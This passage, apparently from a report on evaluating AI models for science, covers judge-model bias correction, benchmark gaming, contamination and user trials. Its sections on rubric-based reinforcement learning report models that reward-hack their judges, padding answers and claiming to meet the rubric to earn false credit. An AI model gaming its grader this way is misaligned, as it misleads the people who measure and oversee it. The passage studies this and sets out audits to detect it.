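Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data such as protein structures, and its formula for an average comes from survey sampling. For a benchmark, it works like this:

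1. The judge model scores all the answers.
2. Experts label a random sample of them without seeing the judge's scores.
3. For each answer in the sample, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the expert's, then averages the differences.
4. The evaluator adds that average to the judge's average on the remaining answers.

As a formula:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here f is the judge's score and y is the expert's, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. N is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and n is the number that both scored. For the lenient judge above, the first part is about 0.80 and the second is about −0.10, so the estimate is about 0.70. Estimates made this way are right on average, however biased the judge is.

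The variance also has two parts:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

With expert labels alone, the variance of the estimated average score would be Var(y)/n, where y is an expert's label and n is the number of answers experts labelled. When the estimate also uses an automated judge's scores, its variance has two parts. The first nearly vanishes when the judge has scored many answers, and the second depends on how much the judge's error varies from one answer to the next.

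The experts must grade a random sample of answers, and the judge must not have been tuned on that sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions until its scores fit the 100 expert labels needs new expert labels for the correction.

The method also treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so any error the experts share, such as overlooking invented references, carries over into the corrected score.

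### A worked case

Suppose a model's true pass rate is 70%, experts have labelled 100 of its answers, and only the judge has scored another 10,000. With the expert labels alone, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, so the 95% interval extends about 9 points either way.

Now let the judge be wrong about 10% of the answers, passing 5% that should fail and failing 5% that should pass. The difference y − f is then −1 for 5% of the answers, +1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The standard error falls to

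√(0.21/10,000 + 0.10/100) = 0.032

If the judge is wrong about 35% of the answers, again equally in both directions, the standard error becomes

√(0.21/10,000 + 0.35/100) = 0.059

This is worse than ignoring the judge. The break-even point in this example is an error rate of about 21%.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the harm from a poor judge by multiplying its scores by a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (judge's average) + average of (y − λf)

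Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value of λ depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the experts'.

| | Judge wrong on 10% | Judge wrong on 35% |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert labels only** | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| **Corrected, full weight** | 0.032 | 0.059 |
| **Corrected, best weight** | 0.030 (λ = 0.75) | 0.045 (λ = 0.17) |

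A judge that errs in only one direction is no harder to correct. If all of the 10% were wrong passes, the standard error at full weight would be 0.030, slightly lower than with balanced errors.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels, and a bad estimate can add more error than the judge removes. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the tuned method helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.24 for 20. The judge that is wrong on 35% of answers has a correlation of 0.17, so using it with only 20 labels would probably increase the error. Pass/fail scores are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

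Scoring 10,000 answers is also poor value here. At $0.10 each they cost about $1,000, enough for about 126 more expert labels at $8 each. With those labels, experts alone would reach a standard error of 0.030, as good as the corrected estimate with the best weight. Scoring only 1,000 extra answers costs about $110 and still lowers the standard error to 0.035 at full weight, whereas spending $110 on more expert labels would lower it only to 0.043. Few science benchmarks have thousands of questions (LifeSciBench has 750), and repeated attempts at the same question add less information than new questions.

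### How many labels a judge saves

When the judge has scored far more answers than the experts have, the share of expert labels it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its scores and theirs. This share varies widely among the judges from earlier sections.

| What the judge scored | Correlation with experts | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer architecture answers, with a reference answer | 0.79 | 62% |
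| Research ideas | 0.59 | 35% |
| Hypotheses from scientists' own papers | At most 0.35 | At most 12% |
| Preferences between literature answers | 0.30 | 9% |

The architecture figure comes from the published counts for ten models pooled together. The correlation for any one model is probably lower, because part of the agreement comes from distinguishing good models from bad ones. Even so, the correction evidently saves the most where a reference answer exists and the least for open literature questions, where expert time is most expensive.

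Squaring the correlation also removes its sign. A metric that reliably gives worse answers higher scores can save as many labels as one that gives better answers higher scores, because the correction can use a negative weight.

To compare two models, evaluators should have experts and the judge score both models' answers to the same questions, then estimate the difference between the models directly. The judge's scores improve this estimate more when its score differences correlate strongly with the experts'. Gao and colleagues found that using separate questions for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Their corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. However, they tested only machine translation, and the standard significance test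 gave too many false positives when there were few human scores.

### The limit for the strongest models

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that agrees with experts no more often than the evaluated model is right can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The theorem assumes that each answer either passes or fails, that experts label a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' labels then cannot exceed 0.5, so 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give at most the precision of 200 labels alone. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same scores can beat the weighted correction.

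The reason is easiest to see with a very good model. If experts would pass 95% of its answers, the evaluation comes down to finding the 5% that fail. A judge that agrees with the experts 95% of the time makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find, and its value depends on which mistakes they are:

| Judge with 95% agreement | Squared correlation | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
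| Catches every failure, but also fails 5% of answers wrongly | 0.47 | 190 labels |
| Makes equal numbers of both mistakes | 0.22 | 129 labels |
| Passes every answer | 0 | 100 labels |

Since many judges are lenient, the true value for a strong model will often be in the lower half of this range.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations. With pass/fail scores, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now obsolete, but the theorem's limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model under test, so a better judge doesn't help if the model under test has improved just as much.

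The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the highest possible gain is a factor of four. Reference answers can make judging easier than answering. The computer architecture judge agreed with experts on 89% of answers, although only about 55% of the answers were correct. But the original limit would apply again to a model that got 92% of the same questions right, unless the judge also agreed with experts more often on that model's answers.

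### Panels of judges

A majority vote of several judges can be more accurate than a single judge if the judges make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is still right only 80% of the time.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how independent the errors of very different judges are. They compared three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. The texts included chemistry answers, chatbot replies about health and learners' essays.

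The judges were mostly wrong on the same cases. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors that a decision model called Jev made most confidently on the graded scales. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 96.0% of them repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the judges' median verdict never significantly improved on the best single judge.

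Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes by the judges. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters also disagreed, and the raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria. The graded scales came from essays, conversations and general questions, so the 96.0% doesn't apply directly to scientific answers. But the judge models that re-scored ScholarQA-CS2 probably shared many errors too.

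A panel of models can still even out the quirks of one judge. But agreement among the models doesn't show that a verdict is right, so the panel's average needs the same correction from expert labels as a single judge's scores.

### Sending doubtful answers to experts

An evaluator can also let the judge decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an expert. This requires the judge to be less confident when it is wrong. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the learners' essays, its confidence did not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones.

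Rao and Callison-Burch sent the doubtful cases to a more expensive language model. This often cut the cost by more than half. However, Jev combined with a fast, low-priced model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable thresholds. The fallback model tended to repeat the errors that mattered. Experts would probably correct more of the cases sent to them, but nobody would review the errors the judge made confidently.

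Having experts label only the answers that the automated judge scores with low confidence can also distort the estimate of the model's average, because the judge's errors on the other answers may differ in size. Suppose the judge has low confidence on 20% of the answers and scores them 15 points too high on average, but scores the other 80% only 2 points too high. The average should then be lowered by 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 points. An evaluator who applied the correction from the low-confidence answers to all of them would subtract 15 points.

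The solution is to sample both groups at random, with proportionally more labels for the doubtful one, and weight each group's correction by its size. In the worked case, suppose the judge is wrong about 30% of the doubtful answers and 5% of the others, still 10% overall. The best split of the 100 labels gives 38 to the doubtful fifth, which lowers the standard error from 0.032 to 0.029. Dorner and colleagues likewise found that dividing the answers into groups rarely overcomes their limit for the strongest models.

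### Which decisions the labels can support

Without any expert labels, an automated judge's scores can show that a new version of a system is much worse than the last, or which of several systems is weakest. They can't support a statement such as "scientists would accept 80% of these answers", because nobody has measured the judge's bias.

With expert labels on about 100 randomly chosen answers and the more accurate judge in the worked case, an evaluator could report that experts would accept roughly 64% to 76% of the model's answers. That range is enough to show that the model meets a requirement of 60%, but not enough to show that it meets one of 67%.

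Each model needs its own labels, because a judge may be lenient with one model and strict with another. At $8 a label, the labels for ten models would cost about $8,000. A related method, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops further, uses the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers. If a judge passes 90% of good answers, 20% of bad ones and 69% overall, the share of good answers is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 70%. An evaluator could save money by reusing the 90% and 20% from an earlier model, but the result will be wrong if the judge's rates differ for the new model.

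Choosing between two good models takes many more labels. In the table, the two models are assumed to get different verdicts on a quarter of the questions, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap between them. The judge's score differences have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts', and the judge has scored far more questions than the experts have.

| True gap between the models | Questions for experts, without a judge | Questions for experts, with a judge | Expert cost with a judge |
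|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 120 | $1,900 |
| 5 points | 780 | 500 | $8,000 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 3,100 | $50,000 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that evaluators who count the judge's scores as expert labels will greatly underestimate how many expert labels they need. Most science benchmarks don't have enough questions to detect a gap of 2 points, even if the money is available.

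All of these corrections apply to averages, and they leave the verdict on each individual answer as it was.

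## What happens when a benchmark becomes a target

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which models to release and how to train them, and a score can then rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart warned more generally in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

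When a benchmark becomes a target, its scores can become misleading in four main ways. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The questions or answers can get into the training data or turn up in a web search. The developer can train the model on material that resembles the test. If a judge model does the scoring, the developer can also train the model directly to raise the judge's scores.

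### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of an endless supply of questions correctly. The developer tests each version on its own set of 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version would get about 84%, with the extra 4 points due to luck. With three versions the excess would be about 2 points, and with 27 it would be between 5 and 6.

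A developer usually gives every version the same 200 questions, which reduces how much choosing the best version inflates the reported score. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together and doesn't affect which version comes first. If this shared luck makes up three quarters of the variance in scores, choosing the best version adds only about 2 points.

Versions of a model also differ in quality, so part of the top-scoring version's lead may be real. If the versions' true accuracies vary as much as luck makes their scores vary, the top scorer of ten will score about 6 points above the average, and about half of that lead will remain on new questions. The developer is right to pick that version, but should test it on new questions before publishing a score.

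Singh and colleagues analysed data on 243 models from 42 providers on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes for the better of two answers. They found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the ones they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4 in 2025. This doesn't prove that luck raised Llama 4's published score, because the versions may have differed a great deal. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

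The Arena relies on human votes and general questions, but the same statistics apply to an automated science benchmark. Outsiders could at least detect private tests on the Arena, but when a developer downloads a benchmark and runs it in-house, nobody else knows how many versions of its model the developer tried.

### Answers that leak

The effect of contamination depends on how good the model already is. If a model would solve a share a of the questions unaided, and has seen the answers to a random share c of them, its expected score is

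a + c(1 − a)

When 10% of the answers leak, a model that would have scored 60% scores 64%, but one that would have scored 90% scores only 91%. Leaks therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong models, even when every model has seen the same answers.

Models that search the web can also find the answers during the test. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) had to deal with this in *DR Tulu*, where they tested a small open model, also called DR Tulu, that searches for sources and writes reports with citations. One of their tests had 47 questions about gene variants that cause disease. Medical experts had published the answers in the supplementary files of a 2025 paper, so the team blocked every search result that led to the paper or its files.

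The team couldn't do the same for commercial systems, which run their own searches. None of those systems cited the paper, which is reassuring, but a system can read a page without citing it. They did not measure how many points an open search would have added.

A doctor with a question about one of these variants would probably want the system to find that paper. Blocking the paper makes sense because the test is meant to measure whether a system can assemble the evidence itself, as it would have to for a variant that no expert group has reviewed. But this makes the score a weaker measure of how useful the system is when a good review exists.

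Repeating a test won't reliably expose this kind of leak. When Shao and colleagues sent the same 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, on average only 7.7 of the top ten results were the same, and after a week the average was 6.0. A page with the answers could therefore appear in one run and be missing from the next.

### Practice that resembles the test

A developer can also raise a score without seeing any of the test questions, by training on similar ones. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have improved at answering Arena users' questions, but the result doesn't show that it improved at anything else. Access to this data is unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a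 fifth of it, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

The *DR Tulu* experiments show a similar pattern with scientific questions. The team compared three kinds of fixed rubric by using each to train an early version of the model for 500 steps on questions about the scientific literature. They then tested the trained models on four benchmarks. ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA ask for answers from the research literature, HealthBench covers medicine, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics.

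| Rubrics used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | HealthBench | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (before training)** | 73.4 | 68.6 | 37.5 | 39.4 |
| **One general rubric for all questions** | 80.6 | 65.0 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| **Written by a model from memory** | 83.2 | 66.6 | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| **Written by a model after a web search** | 82.8 | 66.9 | 37.9 | 39.3 |

ScholarQA-CS2 scores rose by 7 to 10 points, while scores on nearly all the other benchmarks stayed level or fell. ResearchQA tests much the same skill as ScholarQA-CS2, and its scores fell by 2 to 4 points, so the ScholarQA-CS2 gains are not enough to conclude that the model became better at literature questions.

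Citations probably explain much of the difference. They make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, and the team rewarded good citations during training. In the final, much longer training run, the model's ScholarQA-CS2 score rose from 72.3 to 88.3, and better citation scores account for about 11 of those 16 points. Scientists value good citations, but ScholarQA-CS2's judge grades them leniently, so part of the gain may not be real.

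Training can even raise a model's long-form scores while lowering its accuracy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to imitate a published collection of answers raised its ResearchQA score from 55.9 to 67.4 but lowered its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level multiple-choice test, from 42.9% to 31.0%. Some of that drop may have come from the model losing the habit of working through multiple-choice questions, rather than losing knowledge.

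### Training on the judge's own score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For long-form answers, the grader is often a judge model with a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what the model is then learning to maximise:

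judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Picking the best of ten versions of a model inflates its score mainly through noise, while training a model on a very large number of scored answers inflates its score mainly through the judge's bias. If the judge slightly favours long answers, training will make the model's answers longer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The problem existed before rubrics, when developers trained language models on reward models that gave each answer a single overall score. Those reward models tended to favour length and style. Rubrics were supposed to reduce this bias because each criterion covers something specific.

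#### How much of an improvement is false

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 science questions and, separately, on about 12,500 medical ones, with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, grading its answers. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a credit as false only if all three models rejected it.

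| Judge used in training | False share of new credits, medicine | False share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| **Strong** | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the science run with the weak judge, three quarters of the apparent new progress was false. That share is of the new credits, not the whole score, and it can rise just because real improvements run out. But scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, confirm that the weak judge eventually did harm. The score of the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

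The judge gave false credit in three ways, about equally often. It passed criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them, counted things the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about one seventh as often.

Better judging solved only part of the problem. The three leading models rated the trained model's answers above the original model's when they used the rubrics, but leading models that judged without rubrics rated the original model's answers higher. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward an answer for what it includes and don't cover other faults. All these judgments came from models, so they don't directly show which answers scientists would have preferred.

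#### Points for advice nobody needed

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the largest gap between a rubric score and a held-out check. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics whose points they added up, then scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways. One score used detailed criteria for each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The other used criteria that doctors had agreed on and the team had kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

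| Model | Detailed criteria | Doctors' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| **Trained on added-up points** | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| **Trained on grouped criteria** | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The trained model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

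The team traced much of the loss to the way points are added up. A correct decision about emergency care can earn as many points as a reminder to drink enough water, and the reminder is much easier to produce. Length was not the main cause, because cutting the answers by 42% left the doctors' score about the same.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the score by about the same amount, roughly 1 point. Anyone who writes a scientific rubric could run the same test, for example by deleting the control group from a sound experimental plan.

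For the last row of the table, the team combined the criteria into a few groups. A group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a named serious fault. This recovered more than a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria, but the score stayed well below the untrained model's. A judge model, rather than doctors, scored the answers on the doctors' criteria.

#### Why the result for science is unclear

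The same team also trained Qwen3-4B on science rubrics. Two judge models, neither shown a rubric, then compared its answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, preferred it in 90%. Whether training seemed to have greatly improved the answers or made them much worse therefore depended on the judge.

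The model also improved on other benchmarks after the training. Its ResearchQA score rose from 51.8 to 62.9, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1% to 44.7%. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a judge's grading bias can't explain that gain, but 3.6 points is only about seven questions. Scientists would have to read the long answers to determine which judge graded them correctly.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report an even larger rise. Their model's score on science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643 after training with a very small judge model, which had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts. The team checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers to general questions by hand and agreed with 91% of them. But those answers came from a fixed collection, whereas training pushes a model towards the kinds of answer that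 its judge overrates. A judge can therefore pass a check like this and still be unreliable on the trained model's answers.

A trained model may learn to say that its own answers are good. *OPD Before RL*, a 2026 study of rubric training, found that answers could earn high scores merely by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. It also reports that scores fell when a model regraded the suspicious answers and had to quote the text that met each criterion.

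#### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking by revising DR Tulu's rubrics during training. At each training step, a second model read several of DR Tulu's answers to the same question, along with the sources it had found, and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that the existing rubric didn't cover, and others penalised tricks such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look accurate. A program then dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those that separated the answers best.

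With these rubrics, more varied questions and much longer training, scores rose on all four benchmarks: by 16.0 points on ScholarQA-CS2, 14.7 on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchQA and 6.4 on DeepResearchBench. Training on rubrics can therefore produce gains that carry over to other tests, at least when those tests' own judge models do the scoring. The changing rubrics added at most about 2 points on average over fixed ones.

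Shao and colleagues found that the training score and the benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. But the training score was a poor guide for comparing different runs. A version that skipped an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated good examples, earned a higher training score than the standard version but did much worse on the benchmarks.

### How a wrong key can punish correct reasoning

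A wrong answer key lowers a model's score in a test, but in training it can also change how the model reasons. Take the question from Humanity's Last Exam about the angles between stars, where the key gave −√2 and the correct answer was 2 − √2. Suppose a developer trains on it and the model makes eight attempts. Seven derive the correct answer and earn 0, while one makes a mistake, arrives at −√2 and earns 1. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

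advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

Here the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the faulty attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven correct attempts gets −0.38. Training then makes the faulty attempt more likely and the correct ones less likely.

If a question's answer key is wrong and all eight attempts are correct, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The harm therefore depends on how often the model happens to match the wrong key, which is unlikely when the key is an arbitrary number but common when the question has four options or asks for a yes or no.

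Judge models make similar errors when they reject content that meets a criterion. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on science criteria with the majority verdict of the three leading models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected a criterion in 4.4% of cases and wrongly accepted one in 19.8%. Its mistakes were therefore much more likely to reward poor content than to penalize good content, although it may wrongly reject unusual but correct reasoning more often than the 4.4% average suggests.

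### What a flawed benchmark can still show

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable and has studied why they have driven progress anyway.

The magazine gives two examples of benchmarks' influence. In 1987 a speech recognition benchmark showed that the most advanced AI of the time did no better than simple statistical methods, a result that helped bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012 a neural network easily beat the other programs on ImageNet, and the deep learning boom followed. In both cases the comparison between methods mattered more than the scores. ImageNet showed which method was better even though its selection of photographs was skewed.

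Errors that affect all models about equally can change the scores without changing the rankings much, as happened with the errors corrected in Humanity's Last Exam. If every developer publishes the best of ten scores, all the scores are too high by a similar amount and the order stays roughly right.

Distortions that affect models unequally can change their ranking. If one developer tests 27 versions and another tests one, the first can gain a lead of 5 to 6 points by luck alone. A grader that mishandles one model's notation can distort a ranking even more, as happened on PHYBench.

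### Do solved problems show understanding?

In September 2026, mathematicians had a related argument about open problems rather than test questions. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field. It appeared a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

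The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they argue, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will rise without the understanding that used to come with it. They also complain about rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work.

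This is an unusual form of Goodhart's law because the score is accurate. The models do solve the problems, but there is disagreement about what solving them shows.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen replied that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen thinks that a computer-checked proof is useful even if nobody fully understands it, and that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery.

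M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, agrees in the other response that understanding matters more than results. But for decades universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for producing results, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, disputes the claim that understanding is the main goal of mathematics. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. But he agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and in the process discovered how repeated differences between powers behave.

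The economist Joshua Gans is more sceptical of the medallists. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he compares their worry to the loss of library browsing, where people looking for one book often found a more useful one beside it. Readers gave that up when articles moved online.

The number of solved problems is still good evidence that a model can solve problems. It will take longer to find out whether AI's solutions also bring understanding. The medallists' own account suggests that solving problems and gaining understanding will still go together if mathematicians can simplify the proofs, teach them and use their methods elsewhere. The medallists' worry will have been justified if the proofs are left unread in a database.

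### Private questions, new questions and repeated audits

#### Private questions

Keeping the questions and answers private is the most direct protection against contamination. It does little to prevent selection, because a developer who can submit many versions can still publish only the best score. It also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, as the auditors of CritPt discovered.

Singh and colleagues propose limiting the number of private tests and publishing every result. They suggest at most three versions per company at a time, which in the earlier example would reduce the excess due to luck from about 4 points to 2. Companies also could not withdraw a score, and this rule matters more because they could still run several rounds of three. With all the scores published, readers can work out how much luck may have raised the best one.

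#### New questions

Replacing a benchmark's questions regularly makes memorised answers useless, but developers can still train models for its format. Training on Chatbot Arena's data doubled a model's win rate on questions of the same kind, even though the site's users ask new questions every day.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can expose contamination, but only if the effect is large. With 200 questions in each set and a score of about 80%, the difference has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. The score might also drop because the new questions are harder. A fair comparison would include a model that was finished before the old questions were published, since that model can't have seen either set in training.

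#### Repeated audits

Reward hacking develops during training, so a single check at the start will miss it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an audit in which, every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another company scores the same answers as the training judge. A second judge that is merely stricter will give scores that are lower by a steady amount, but if its scores fall while the training judge's rise, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

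Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability of it writing those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as training succeeds. With the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through training, near the point where the three leading models' scores peaked, although the training judge's scores kept rising. The measure followed the leading models' scores closely in all four training runs, but four runs are too few to justify relying on it elsewhere.

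An audit by another model can miss faults that both judges overlook, and in science the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagreed almost completely. Some audits therefore need experts to read new answers from the trained model. At $8 a label, an audit with 100 labels costs $800. Two such audits, combined with a judge that is wrong on 10% of answers, could reveal a drop of about 9 points or more between two stages of training. They could catch a collapse like the 28-point one on the doctors' criteria, but not a slow decline of a few points.

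## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness to scientists

An expert can approve of an answer that doesn't help anyone's research. To judge whether a model is useful, researchers have to study what happens after someone reads its answers. A scientist might finish a task sooner, make fewer mistakes, run more experiments that work, or publish more results that other laboratories can reproduce. Measuring any of these effects requires a comparison with similar people who work without the model, and random assignment is the most reliable way to set one up. Most of the evidence so far concerns time saved, because a trial can measure that in an afternoon, while it can take years to learn whether a result holds up.

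### How a correct answer can fail its user

A benchmark question normally contains everything needed to answer it, but a scientist's question may not. A biologist might ask why a cell culture is dying without mentioning that the laboratory has just changed its supplier of growth medium. The model could give a correct list of common causes that leaves out the real one. Users can also misread a good answer, for instance by picking the wrong item from a list of possibilities.

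Checking can also take so long that a correct answer saves no time. Let D be the time a task takes without the model, C the time spent asking and checking, and p the chance that the answer is right. If a wrong answer is worthless and the scientist always notices it, the task takes C + (1 − p) × D with the model, so

time saved = p × D − C

For a task that takes an hour unaided, this gives:

| Type of answer | Chance it is right | Asking and checking | Time saved |
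|---|---|---|---|
| Long report with many citations | 95% | 40 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Short answer from a weaker model | 80% | 10 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Proof that a computer can check | 10% | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

A benchmark score estimates only p. The weaker model in the table saves more than twice as much time as the stronger one, and the proof is worth attempting even though the attempt usually fails. Checking times differ greatly between fields. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a mathematical proof can be tested against formal rules, but checking a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system.

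### Trials in medicine

A trial of medical advice found a very large gap between the medical knowledge in language models and the help people got from them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use.

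| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| **Chose the right course of action** | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out symptoms listed in their scenario. Others received a correct suggestion but didn't include it in their final answer. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

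All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also members of the public, who often can't tell which symptoms matter. Professionals have done better with a system designed for them. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with conventional resources or with a specially configured GPT model. The clinician and the model each gave an opinion, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources.

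The model alone scored 90% in that trial, though the difference from the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. The design of the interface may therefore matter as much as the model's accuracy, and a benchmark that feeds questions straight to the model doesn't test the interface. But both trials used written cases, so neither measured patient outcomes.

### Trials in biology

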